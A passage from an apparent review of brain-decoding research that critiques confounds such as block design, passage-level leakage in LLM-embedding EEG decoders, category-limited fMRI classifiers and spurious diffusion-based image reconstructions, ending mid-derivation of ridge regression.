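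The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, added a within-subject test. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on one blocked session and tested them on another with the blocks in a different order. Accuracy fell to chance, even on raw recordings.

The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated their first result, because they had used unfiltered data by mistake. When they filtered the data to keep only activity between 55 and 95 cycles per second, the original network scored about 22% and a newer one 48.8%. They argued that such fast activity is unlikely to carry drift that lasts for minutes.

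They also ran the trained classifiers on the blank-screen periods between blocks. If the classifiers relied on drift, they should have assigned each blank period to the block just before or just after it. The classifiers did so 4% to 9% of the time, and chance is 5%. They attributed Li and colleagues' result to sessions of more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, which in their view left the participant inattentive and the recording dominated by drift. In their own interleaved experiment, accuracy with arbitrary block labels was at most 15.8% when they pooled the data from all six people.

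The reply makes it less likely that drift explains all of the 48.8%, but doesn't rule it out. Filtering removes slow shifts in voltage, but the strength of fast activity can also change slowly, for instance as muscles in the scalp tense. The blank-screen test is hard to interpret because a classifier trained on people looking at pictures may do badly on a blank screen for reasons unrelated to drift. When Palazzo and colleagues used the true labels in their interleaved experiment, which lasted about eleven and a half minutes, every classifier scored between 2.1% and 3.0%. So neither team could identify the category when the pictures came in random order. Palazzo and colleagues attribute this to weaker responses in rapid, mixed sequences. Even if they are right, the interleaved result is more relevant to reading thoughts, because thoughts don't come in blocks of fifty of the same kind.

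A permutation test would not have caught the problem, because with one block per category, no shuffle of the recorded data can separate category from block. Shuffling labels among individual trials breaks the link between label and block, so accuracy on the shuffled data falls to chance and the real score looks highly significant. Shuffling labels between whole blocks only renames the categories and leaves the accuracy the same.

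How researchers divide their data also matters in less extreme designs. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* compared ways of dividing three EEG datasets with 74 participants in total. For one type of classifier, accuracy differed by up to 12.7% depending on whether the division split blocks between the training and test sets.

### Recognising the passage instead of the word

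Random order doesn't help when the material has an order of its own, as text does. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded EEG from one person who read stories and newspaper articles one word at a time for about 51 hours. They trained a decoder to convert each half-second of EEG into a list of numbers that matched a language model's internal numbers for the corresponding word. The decoder identified a word by choosing the candidate whose numbers were closest to its output.

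Each layer of the language model had its own decoder. At layer 0, the numbers that represent a word depend only on the word itself, so "hand" has the same numbers wherever it appears. From layer 1 on, they also depend on the preceding text, and more so in deeper layers. One version of the decoder used a single half-second of EEG, and another also used the EEG from earlier words.

The researchers tested both versions on 50 common content words, with one occurrence of each among the candidates, so guessing would give 2% accuracy. At layer 0, the decoders were right about 5% of the time. At layer 8, the version that used earlier EEG reached 33%.

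However, the 50 candidates came from different passages. From layer 1 on, each candidate's numbers depend partly on its passage, so a decoder could find the right candidate by recognising the passage, without learning anything about the word. To measure this, Marquardt and colleagues replaced the decoder's output for each word with its output for the word before. The swapped output comes from the same passage and almost the same position, but contains no information from the EEG response to the word being tested.

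| Layer | EEG used | Accuracy | Accuracy after the swap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One word | 5.1% | 2.7% | 2.4 points |
| 0 | One word and earlier ones | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.6 points |
| 1 | One word | 12.8% | 7.2% | 5.6 points |
| 20 | One word | 15.4% | 11.2% | 4.2 points |
| 1 | One word and earlier ones | 29.6% | 21.9% | 7.7 points |
| 8 | One word and earlier ones | 33.0% | 27.9% | 5.1 points |

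At layer 8 the swap recovered 27.9 of the 33 percentage points, which leaves about five for the word itself. This split is approximate, because information about the word and the passage may not be additive. Even so, the decoder with the most impressive accuracy got most of it from information about the passage.

Recognising a passage from EEG is still decoding, provided the decoder isn't just recognising the recording session. The participant read the texts in order, so words from the same passage usually also shared a session and electrode placement. Marquardt and colleagues tested whether the session explained the decoder's performance by swapping outputs between nearby stretches of the same text. Outputs swapped in from a different session preserved about three quarters as much of the performance as outputs from the same session, so most of the information that nearby stretches share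 seems to come from the text rather than the session.

It would be hard to use that information without a list, though. The researchers computed each candidate's numbers from the actual text that came before it, and someone trying to read an unknown text from EEG would need to decode that text first. The 5% accuracy at layer 0 doesn't depend on knowing the passage, but the 50 words make up only about 5% of the words the participant read. All of these accuracies are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same test data to decide when to stop training.

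### Which baseline tests which explanation

| Baseline | What researchers do | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Label shuffling | Retrain and retest with randomly reassigned labels | The score is luck |
| Most frequent answer | Give the commonest answer every time | The decoder benefits from unequal frequencies |
| Context only | Keep the passage or the block and remove the item | The decoder recognises the circumstances, not the content |
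| No signal | Replace the recording with noise or nothing | The prior or another part of the pipeline supplies the answer |

Label shuffling is the baseline with the least bearing on an open-ended claim, because beating it shows only that a decoder can distinguish the listed items under the test conditions. A decoder that doesn't beat it has no demonstrated ability. Researchers run a related check on language model probes by training them on arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

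Always guessing the most frequent answer is a harder baseline to beat in open language than on a balanced list. In the reading experiment, the 50 most common words of any kind made up about 44% of the text, so a decoder limited to words like "the" and "of" could be right fairly often and still miss nearly everything a reader would want to know. Scoring rare words separately shows whether a decoder has this problem.

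No-signal baselines matter for open-ended decoding because a decoder without a list of candidate answers usually relies on a prior. Feeding noise to a text decoder, or shuffling the brain data before reconstructing images, shows how much of the score the prior can produce alone.

Li and colleagues used a baseline of this kind to test another claim from the 2017 experiment. Spampinato and colleagues had trained an image classifier to reproduce codes derived from the EEG, and described the result as brain-guided computer vision. Li and colleagues replaced those codes with random numbers that were similar for pictures of the same category. The new classifier did as well or better, so the EEG data had contributed nothing that random codes could not provide.

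A decoder can beat a no-signal baseline without reading the content, because it can get the context from the recording. When Marquardt and colleagues replaced all the EEG with a placeholder, the decoder that used earlier words could rely only on each word's position in the text. In a test with several hundred candidate words from a single passage, it then ranked the right word in its top ten only about 2 to 4 percentage points more often than shuffled outputs did, at every layer from 1 on. The information about the passage had come from the EEG, and only the swap revealed how much the decoder depended on it. Likewise, a system that recognised the topic from a recording and used a language model to write the sentences could do far better than it would on noise without decoding a single word.

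## Experiments that sort brain activity into fixed categories

In a landmark classification experiment, *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001), six people were scanned with fMRI while they looked at eight kinds of picture: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled patterns. Each of the twelve scanning runs had one 24-second block of pictures per category. For each category, the team estimated one pattern of activity from the even-numbered runs and another from the odd-numbered runs, using an area on the underside of the brain that responds to objects. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the chair pattern from one half of the data correlated better with the chair pattern from the other half than with the shoe pattern.

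These pairwise comparisons were correct 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a pattern had to match its own category better than all seven others, accuracy was 83%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was 100% for faces, houses and scrambled images, and 67% for bottles and scissors. The normal-curve model described earlier predicts the overall drop almost exactly, since 96% accuracy between two items implies 83% among eight. The model also predicts about 24% for 1,000 categories, but the Telugu test showed that such long extrapolations are unreliable.

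The analysis also depended on the list of categories because, before comparing patterns, Haxby and colleagues subtracted each voxel's average response to all eight categories within each half of the data. Someone with only a single unlabelled recording could not compute this average and would have to take it from the training data.

### Private decisions and other people's brains

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) tried to decode a decision that only the participant knew. Eight people chose whether to add or subtract, then waited between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds before two numbers appeared. They then picked their answer from four numbers, which included the correct sum and difference, and their answer revealed which task they had chosen. Because the four numbers appeared in random positions, participants couldn't prepare a finger movement while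 they waited, so the classifier couldn't have been detecting one.

The researchers trained classifiers on small clusters of voxels across the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. Accuracy during the wait was highest in the medial prefrontal cortex, at 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the best result from many locations, so it probably overstates the accuracy somewhat. Overall activity there was the same for both intentions, so it is less likely that the classifier was only detecting a difference in effort between the tasks.

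However, the classifier sorted groups of trials rather than individual decisions. For each run, Haynes and colleagues combined the roughly sixteen trials on which a person had chosen addition into one pattern, and did the same for subtraction. They used the person's later answers to group the trials, even in the run they kept for testing. The experiment therefore shows that the two intentions produce different patterns of activity, but not that anyone could have identified a particular choice before the person revealed it. Haynes cautioned in Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions* that the research couldn't lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers first have to observe people thinking the various kinds of thoughts.

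Both teams compared each person's brain activity only with that person's own earlier activity. In *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States*, Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009) tested whether a classifier could identify the task a person was doing without being trained on that person's data. They combined data from eight fMRI studies with 130 participants in total, all recorded on the same scanner. The tasks included judging whether words rhymed and deciding whether to accept a gamble. The classifier identified a new person's task correctly 80% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

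This is strong evidence that the broad pattern of activity during a task is similar from person to person. But each task came from a separate study, so the classifier could also have used other differences between the studies, such as what was on the screen or how often people pressed a button. It also identified only the kind of task, such as considering a gamble, and not which gamble it was or whether the person would take it.

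### Labels drawn from the sleepers' own dreams

In the experiments above, researchers chose the categories and then arranged for people to see or think about them. Researchers can't arrange what people dream about, so Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep*, collected dream reports first. Three people slept in an fMRI scanner while wearing EEG electrodes. When the EEG showed a pattern associated with dreaming, usually two or three minutes after they fell asleep, the researchers woke them, asked what they had been dreaming, and let them go back to sleep. Each person gave about 200 reports.

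*睡眠中の脳活動パターンからの夢の内容の解読*, Horikawa and Kamitani's Japanese summary of the study, describes how they turned these reports into labels. They extracted the nouns for objects and scenes, translated them into English and grouped them using WordNet, a database of word meanings. For example, "boy" and "man" became "male", and "automobile" and "bus" became "car". This produced about 20 common categories per person, and they marked whether each one appeared in each report. They then collected pictures of the categories from the web, scanned the participants looking at them while awake, and trained decoders on those scans. They tested the decoders on scans from the nine seconds of sleep before each awakening.

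The researchers first tested decoders that chose between two categories, such as "male" and "car", using only pairs with enough dreams to give a stable result. Across the three people, the decoders performed significantly above chance on 137 of 405 pairs. When the researchers combined the pairwise decoders to detect whether each category was present, they detected 18 of 60 categories significantly above chance. If the threshold was the usual 5%, luck would produce about 20 significant pairs and three significant categories. The dreams therefore clearly evoked some of the same patterns as waking vision, but the decoders did not perform significantly above chance on the other two thirds of the pairs.

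The labels covered the most common objects in the dreams because they were taken from descriptions the sleepers had already given. For a new dream, the list is a guess based on earlier ones. Horikawa and Kamitani argue that it is a good guess, because 59 of the 60 categories appeared in both the first and second halves of the sleep sessions. This shows that the categories recur, but not how much of any one dream they cover. The labels also omit actions, colours and feelings, so dreams about running for a bus and being run over by one would both be labelled "car".

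Each category had its own score, so the decoder could in principle give them all low scores rather than choosing one. Categories closely related to the reported ones also scored high. Horikawa and Kamitani suggest that these objects might have been in the dream even though the sleeper didn't mention them. Alternatively, related categories may evoke similar patterns. The sleeper's report is the only record of the dream, so researchers can't easily tell which explanation is right.

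The four studies also differ in how much brain activity they needed for each answer.

| Study | People | Choice | Result | Chance | Data behind each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haxby and colleagues | 6 | 8 categories | 83% | 12.5% | Six blocks of 24 seconds |
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 | 2 intentions | 71% | 50% | About 16 trials |
| Poldrack and colleagues | 130 | 8 tasks | 80% | 13% | One person's scans during a task |
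| Horikawa and colleagues | 3 | Pairs of categories | 137 of 405 pairs significant | 50% | 9 seconds of sleep |

Only the dream decoders worked from a single short episode, which is the situation anyone trying to read a passing thought would face.

### When two answers are enough

A decoder can work with only two categories if the person cooperates. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) scanned 54 patients with severe brain injuries diagnosed as vegetative or minimally conscious. They asked the patients to imagine playing tennis, and separately to imagine walking through their home or along familiar streets. Imagining tennis activates an area involved in planning movements, and imagining walking activates one involved in recognising places. Five patients produced the expected activity on request.

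The researchers then asked one of these patients questions such as whether his father had a particular name, and told him to use one kind of imagery for "yes" and the other for "no". They decoded the correct answer to five of the six questions from his brain activity, although doctors had been unable to communicate with him at the bedside. Guessing would get five out of five right about 3% of the time. Sixteen healthy volunteers each answered three questions in the same way, and the researchers decoded all 48 answers correctly.

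The patient translated his answer into one of two kinds of imagery that the researchers had already recorded, so the decoder did not need a model of how a brain represents the name of someone's father, or even "yes". If a question has only two possible answers, the two categories cover both as long as the patient follows the code. They do not cover honest answers such as "sometimes" or "I don't know".

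For the sixth question, the researchers saw almost no activity in either area. Both answers were on the list, so the lack of activity didn't favour either one, unlike in the earlier analysis of speech decoders, where silence meant that the user's word was off the list. The patient might have fallen asleep, missed the question or decided not to answer. A classifier forced to choose between tennis and walking would have reported a "yes" or a "no" anyway. The lack of a response from the other 49 patients doesn't show that they were unconscious either, since a person could be aware but unable to understand the instructions or sustain the imagery.

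In some codes, one of the answers looks the same as no response. *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) describes a possible system for people who have lost almost all movement. The patient answers "yes" by counting backwards, which raises activity in a language area, and "no" by imagining a calm lake, which leaves that activity at its normal level. A patient who had fallen asleep might therefore appear to answer "no" to every question. Monti and colleagues avoided this problem by using a distinct mental task for each answer.

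*Two Seconds to Speak* (2025) tried to make fMRI communication faster by having people perform mental tasks for two seconds at a time. Average accuracy was 78% with two tasks and stayed above chance with three to seven. Mental arithmetic and imagined navigation were most often among the easiest tasks to decode. When participants answered yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 83% using the tasks that had been easiest to decode for each person and 81% using the tasks each person preferred. Patients could therefore probably choose tasks they find comfortable without losing much accuracy.

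By Wolpaw's formula, a yes-or-no answer decoded with 83% accuracy conveys only about a third of a bit. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer raises accuracy to 92% with three answers and 96% with five, if the errors are independent. Twenty reliable yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, and with questions about letters of the alphabet, two mental tasks would be enough to spell any sentence. A decoder that distinguishes only two mental tasks can therefore convey an open-ended message, but only if the user encodes the message as a series of answers, which nobody does when thoughts are unprompted or the person is uncooperative.

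### Cued thoughts and freely chosen ones

A semantic brain-computer interface would let someone communicate a concept, such as "dog" or "hammer", by thinking about its meaning. Rybář, Poli and Daly, in *Using data from cue presentations results in grossly overestimating semantic BCI performance*, point out that users would choose the concept themselves. In most experiments, participants see or hear a cue that tells them what to think about. If the data include the cue, the decoder can succeed by detecting the brain's response to a picture or word on the screen. Seven of the eight EEG designs that Rybář and colleagues list had this problem.

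In one experiment, twelve people saw a picture of an animal or a tool for 0.6 seconds, then a checkerboard and a blank screen for about a second in total. They then spent three seconds on each of four tasks: silently naming the object, picturing it, imagining its sound and imagining how it felt to touch. In a second experiment, seven members of the laboratory saw the picture for one second and then imagined only the object's sound for five seconds.

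While the picture was on the screen, classifiers distinguished animals from tools with average accuracies of about 60% to 62% in the first experiment and up to 71.3% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. During the mental tasks, average accuracy was not significantly above chance in any analysis. Rybář and colleagues acknowledge that if they had included data from the picture period, they could have claimed to decode the concepts.

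EEG may still carry information about imagined concepts despite this failure. The brain's response to a picture begins at a predictable moment, so a classifier can learn what to expect at each point in time. But a person may start imagining a hammer sooner on one trial than on another, which blurs the pattern across trials. Rybář and colleagues mainly used methods that assume consistent timing, and they suggest that more flexible ones might do better.

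In one experiment, people pictured an object after either seeing it or hearing its name. A decoder could identify the object's category only when they had seen it, which suggests that the decoder was detecting a brief memory of the picture rather than newly generated imagery. Results from fMRI are somewhat more encouraging. In one fMRI experiment, 14 people received only the name of a category, animals or tools, and had 40 seconds to recall items from it. A classifier trained on their responses to pictures, sounds, and spoken and written words identified the category with 67% accuracy. The participants chose which animals or tools to recall, but the researchers had chosen the category.

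In *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016) applied models trained to distinguish experimentally induced emotions to people at rest, who were given no emotional cue. The models' outputs varied with people's mood and personality, and predicted the feelings they reported at the time. So a decoder trained on cued states can detect something about uncued ones. But the emotion categories were fixed in advance, so the models could not have identified what a person was sad or angry about.

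A study can therefore let participants choose freely without its decoding being open-ended. Haynes's participants chose freely between adding and subtracting, but the researchers had set both options in advance. Users of a semantic interface would likewise choose from the concepts the device supports.

### Whether the brain uses what a decoder finds

A classifier's success also raises the question of how its labels relate to the brain's own processing. An early form of this dispute concerned individual brain areas. Researchers would find activity in a language-related area, for example, and conclude that a person was using language. Poldrack (2006), in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*, called this reverse inference and pointed out that it depends on how often the same area is active during other tasks. Using a database of published imaging results, he estimated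 that activity in Broca's area, which is closely associated with language, should raise the probability that a task involved language from 50% to only 69%.

The eight-task classifier was partly a response to this problem. It used activity from across the brain, and its accuracy was a direct measure of how often an inference from activity to task was right. But the 80% accuracy applies only when the person is doing one of those eight tasks. In *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017) argued that to be most useful, a decoder has to be open-ended and able to interpret many mental states in any combination. They presented their framework as a step in that direction.

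Even when researchers can reliably infer a category from brain activity, they may learn little about what that activity does. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) criticise the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, the pattern probably represents that information. A classifier will use any difference that helps it separate the labels, whether or not the rest of the brain responds to that difference. Similarly, an engineer may be able to tell which program a computer is running from the electricity it draws, although the program does not use that measurement.

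A category label may also misdescribe what the classifier detects. Rathkopf and colleagues discuss an example from Kay and Naselaris, in which a decoder can tell whether someone is watching an action film or a romantic comedy. The brain area might represent film genres, but it might just as well respond to the greater amount of movement in action films, and the decoder would be equally accurate either way.

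The best argument for treating decodable information as represented is that a neuron works roughly like a linear classifier, adding up weighted inputs and firing if the total is high enough. If a linear classifier can separate faces from houses using the activity in an area, neurons that receive signals from that area could do so too. The argument is stronger when the decoder also works under conditions that rule out simpler explanations. Haxby and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with faces, houses and chairs, matching responses to photographs with responses to line drawings, and still identified the category in 96% of pairwise comparisons. The patterns therefore did not just reflect features peculiar to photographs, such as their brightness.

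Ritchie and colleagues reply that even if the brain can use information in this way, that doesn't show that it does. The classifier also receives different data from a neuron, since each voxel combines the activity of many neurons and the classifier can weigh voxels from a wider area than any single neuron receives signals from. The researchers recommend looking for a connection with behaviour. If a pattern represents the category that someone is judging, clearer patterns should go with faster or more accurate judgements.

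Some information can be decoded from brain activity without showing any relation to task performance. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only Some Spatial Patterns of fMRI Response Are Read Out in Task Performance*, asked people to identify the category of briefly shown objects. They could decode the category from both early visual areas and a higher area that processes shape, but only the information in the higher area was related to whether people answered correctly. That relation is still a correlation, so to show that the brain uses a pattern, researchers would have to alter it and observe a change in behaviour, which is much easier to do in a language model.

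Decoding can still show what someone is seeing or thinking despite this objection. As Rathkopf and colleagues point out, a decoder might reveal a person's thoughts without explaining how the brain works. A doctor who uses one to tell a patient's "yes" from "no" doesn't need a theory of imagery. But the objection matters when a decoder has to handle something new. If the film decoder detects movement rather than genre, it may label a tense, motionless scene from an action film "romantic comedy". A test using clips like those in its training data would not expose the problem, because genre and movement go together in those clips.

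### What would count as mind reading

Rathkopf and colleagues define neuroscientific mind reading by four criteria. Researchers must discern mental content, and they must do so by predicting some property of the experimental condition. During the test, the prediction can't rely on the person deliberately producing conventional symbols, and the algorithm can use only neural data.

By this definition, using a classifier to tell whether someone is seeing a face or a house counts as mind reading, and researchers have been doing that for about twenty years. Monti's exchange with his patient does not count, because the patient was deliberately using a code to communicate. Rathkopf and colleagues are interested in whether a method avoids ordinary communication, not in how useful its results are. Mind reading in this sense need not be the greater achievement, since the patient's answers gave the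 researchers information they wanted, while the classifier only identifies what is on a screen.

They reject a stricter proposal from Tong and Pratte, who call classification of this kind "brain reading" and reserve "mind reading" for results that an observer couldn't get by glancing at what the person was looking at. Rathkopf and colleagues argue that some mental contents are easier to guess than others, and that any line between easy and hard would be arbitrary. They propose judging experiments on four scales instead:

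- granularity, or how finely the decoder distinguishes between contents;
- generalizability, or how much the test differs from the training;
- independence from the stimulus;
- independence from background knowledge.

These scales capture much of the difference between a four-label classifier and an open-ended decoder, but none of them measures coverage. The definition also fits closed tests best. If mind reading means predicting a property of the experimental condition, it's hard to say what a decoder would predict when someone lets their mind wander.

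Rathkopf and colleagues recognise that such a prediction is difficult to check, and describe a partial solution by Rissman and colleagues. Participants wore cameras that automatically photographed their daily lives for three weeks. They later lay in a scanner and looked at photographs from their own cameras and from other people's. A decoder distinguished the two with nearly perfect accuracy, apparently by detecting whether the person remembered the scene. The cameras had recorded what each person experienced, so the researchers could check the decoder's answers without relying on participants' reports. However, the decoder only chose between two answers and didn't describe the memory.

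They also argue that a person can always have a thought more specific than the distinctions an experiment makes. Someone looking at a chair might think "That's a chair", "That's a Barcelona chair", or "That's a Barcelona chair, designed by Mies van der Rohe in 1929", and could keep adding detail indefinitely. They conclude that no technology will accurately reconstruct every possible thought in detail. The argument is convincing against any fixed list of categories, but weaker against a decoder that combines words or features into new descriptions, because that decoder's output could become more detailed too. Finding out how much of that detail could come from the recording would require experiments that test thoughts outside the training categories.

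## Experiments that identify or reconstruct images never used in training

A classifier can only return categories for which researchers have already recorded brain activity. Two approaches avoid this limit. One models how the brain responds to the features of an image, so any image that can be described with those features can be a candidate. The other decodes small parts of an image and combines them into a whole for which nobody has recorded brain activity. Both have worked on images not used in training, but how well they work depends heavily on how much the new images resemble the training images.

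### Predicting brain activity for each candidate

The photograph experiment used an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from content. Researchers describe each image as a list of features, find the weights that best predict each voxel's activity from those features, and choose the candidate whose predicted activity best fits the recording. Adding a candidate takes no new recordings. When Kay and colleagues increased the set from 100 photographs to 1,000, accuracy for one viewer fell only from 92% to 82%. The normal-curve model described earlier would have predicted about 77%. The same fitted models identified 82% of 120 new photographs for that viewer about two months later, and all 12 photographs in a smaller set more than a year later.

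When the decoder chose the wrong photograph, it tended to choose one that looked like the right one, as you would expect from features that described edges and textures but not what the picture showed. A train and a row of houses with similar outlines would be easy to confuse. For the same reason, the decoder might work well on a photograph of a kind of object absent from its training set. But Kay and colleagues tested new photographs without holding out whole categories, so their result doesn't show whether it would.

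Mitchell and colleagues did remove whole categories. In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2008), nine people looked at 60 drawings labelled with nouns, five from each of 12 categories such as tools, insects and vegetables. The features came from text. For each noun, the researchers counted how often it occurs near each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "ride", in a collection of a trillion words. They scaled the 25 counts so that every noun's list had the same overall length, and "celery" scored 0.84 for "eat" on a scale that goes up to 1. The predicted activity of voxel v for word w is

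y_v(w) = c_v1 f_1(w) + c_v2 f_2(w) + … + c_v25 f_25(w)

where f_i(w) is the word's score for verb i, and c_vi is the weight the model has learned for that verb in that voxel. A model that has never received a recording for "celery" can still predict one, because it has learned from other nouns how activity changes with the score for "eat".

In the main test, the researchers trained a model on 58 nouns and used it to predict the activity for two nouns they had left out. They checked whether the two predictions matched the recordings better when paired correctly than when swapped. They then made the test harder in several ways.

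| Test | Nouns in training | Average result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unseen nouns | 58 | 77% correct | 50% |
| Two unseen nouns, with their whole categories removed | 50 | 70% correct | 50% |
| Two unseen nouns from the same category | 58 | 62% correct | 50% |
| One unseen noun among 1,001 words | 59 | 72nd percentile | 50th percentile |

The 70% accuracy is direct evidence that a decoder can handle a kind of content missing from its training. With every vegetable and every vehicle removed from training, the model could still usually tell celery from an aeroplane. Pairs from the same category were harder to tell apart, with three people's models scoring between 68% and 77% and the other six between 52% and 61%.

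The result in the last row is far from naming a noun without a list. A rank at the 72nd percentile means that, on average, about 280 of the other 1,000 words fitted the recording better than the right one. Even that may slightly overstate the decoder's ability. The right answers were all names of objects, while the alternatives were just common words, so part of the score could come from separating objects from everything else.

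Neither this experiment nor the photograph experiment tested coverage or free thought. Both decoders ranked candidates only by how well the predicted activity fitted the recording, so they did not rely on a prior.

### Composing a picture from small parts

Miyawaki and colleagues' flickering-grid experiment used no candidate images. They trained 361 local decoders, one for each square of the ten-by-ten grid, each pair of adjacent squares, and each two-by-two block. Each decoder was an ordinary classifier that estimated what share of its squares were flickering, so it had between two and five possible outputs. They then added up the 361 outputs, weighted to best match the training patterns.

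Each component was therefore a closed-set decoder choosing from a very short list of answers, but together they could draw any of the 2^100 possible patterns. This was possible because the training patterns were random. Each square had an even chance of flickering, regardless of its neighbours, so a decoder for a single square had about 220 examples of it flickering and 220 of it blank, against constantly changing surroundings, and couldn't learn to rely on other parts of the picture. The training algorithm also chose a separate small set of voxels for each local decoder, mostly voxels that respond to its part of the visual field.

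The researchers tested the combined decoder on five shapes, including a plus sign and a square frame, and on the letters n, e, u, r and o. It produced recognisable images from a single 12-second viewing, and could do so even from one two-second scan. The decoder used no prior about images, so it couldn't have filled in partly decoded letters using information about the alphabet.

This is close to the ideal case for getting from a list to an open-ended answer. The researchers knew the parts in advance, could vary each one independently, and recorded from brain areas laid out as a map of the visual field. Few kinds of content divide up so easily. The objects, textures and lighting in a photograph don't vary independently, and it's not clear what parts a worry about rent would have.

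### Photographs made by an image generator

To reconstruct photographs, researchers usually replace the squares with features from a neural network. A translator converts brain activity into those features, and a generator turns the features into a picture. Many recent systems use features from CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. They feed the translated features to a diffusion model, the kind of generator used in text-to-image software. The resulting pictures can be very realistic.

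Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two of these systems, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other, Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Their developers had tested both on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains up to 30,000 fMRI recordings from each of eight people looking at photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues largely reproduced the good results for one of those people. They then retrained the systems on Deeprecon, a smaller dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from the training set. The test also includes simple geometric shapes, which the training set lacks.

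On Deeprecon, both systems still produced realistic pictures, but they looked much less like what the person had seen. Even when the person was looking at a plain shape, the output resembled a photograph. An older method, iCNN, gave fairly faithful results on both datasets. It translates brain activity into the features of VGG19, a 19-layer image-recognition network, and then adjusts an image until the image's features match the translated ones.

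Deeprecon has only about 8,000 recordings per person, which might explain some of the decline, although iCNN still worked on the same data. The comparison is also awkward because iCNN and Deeprecon came from the same research group as the critique. But the rest of the paper is about finding the cause within NSD itself.

Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of the NSD captions so that similar ones appeared close together. The photographs fell into about 40 clusters, a number they judged by eye from the plot. Most clusters contained both training and test images, and each could be described by a single word such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis". For individual test photographs, they could find training photographs with the same subject and nearly the same composition. A decoder could therefore do well on this test by recognising a familiar category and letting the generator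 draw a typical example.

They tested this in two ways. The first compared the features predicted from each test recording with the true features of the test photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. The prediction should have been closest to the test photograph. This almost never happened with CLIP features, but some middle layers of VGG19 had moderate success.

A decoder could identify the category every time and still score near zero on this test. The 8,859 training photographs are divided into 40 clusters of about 220 on average, so a decoder that always found the right cluster and then guessed within it would be right about 0.5% of the time. The test therefore shows that the CLIP translator couldn't pick out the particular photograph, but gives little evidence about whether it could identify the kind of scene.

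The second test used new kinds of scene. The researchers removed a whole cluster, such as the skiing photographs, from training and tested the translator on it. As a control, they trained on an equally large set that still included some photographs from that cluster. They counted an answer as correct if the predicted features were closer to the average for the removed cluster than to that for any of the other 39. Accuracy dropped sharply for every cluster they removed, and was often 0%.

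Guessing would give 2.5%, so 0% is worse than chance. The decoder consistently moved its predictions towards clusters it had been trained on, even though the recordings may well have contained information about skiing that a different decoder could use.

Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the generators on their own by giving each one the true features of a photograph, as a perfect translator would. The two newer systems produced pictures that had the right subject but didn't closely resemble the photograph, while iCNN came close to reproducing it. Within Brain-Diffuser, the features used for the rough first draft preserved the photograph well, but the CLIP features made the final picture less like it. Better brain recordings would not fix this, because CLIP features leave out much of what the person saw.

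### Convincing pictures from shuffled recordings

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and presented the one that scored as most similar to it, a choice that requires already having the photograph. If each picture independently had a one-in-ten chance of resembling the photograph by luck, at least one of the five would do so 41% of the time.

To see how much this selection could achieve alone, Shirakawa and colleagues took the test recordings and shuffled each voxel's values among the photographs. This preserved each voxel's range of values but removed any connection between the pattern across voxels and a particular photograph. They ran the shuffled data through the system, generated five pictures each time and kept the best, and some of the results still looked convincing. These examples show that the procedure can produce good-looking matches from shuffled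 data, but not how often it does. Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected pictures this way, and Shirakawa and colleagues credit a later report with a fairer rule, which was to show three of five pictures chosen at random.

Realistic reconstructions easily mislead people because realism used to be good evidence of accuracy. Suppose a system reproduces what the person saw 20% of the time, and those outputs always look realistic. If only 1% of its wrong outputs look realistic, 96% of its realistic pictures are accurate. If a modern generator makes 95% of the wrong outputs look realistic, only 21% of the realistic pictures are accurate, even though the system still reproduces what the person saw 20% of the time.

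Brain-IT, a system from the Weizmann Institute of Science, received press coverage in autumn 2026. According to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, it builds on an encoding model that learns a separate list of numbers for each voxel, describing what that voxel responds to. Brain-IT predicts both the layout and the content of the image, then passes the predictions to an image generator. Predicting the layout separately could preserve detail that CLIP features lose. But the "eerie accuracy" that the article describes can't by itself show whether the decoder reads new scenes or recognises familiar categories. Tests with held-out categories and shuffled recordings could distinguish between the two.

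### Why predictions stay close to the training images

Shirakawa and colleagues traced the failure on new categories to the translator, which in both systems was a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Let X be a table with one row for each training recording and one column for each voxel. Let Y have one row for each training image and one column for each feature. Ridge regression finds the weights

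W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where λ sets the size of the penalty, I is the identity matrix, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. For a new recording x, the predicted features are

ŷ = Wᵀx = Yᵀ [X (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ x]

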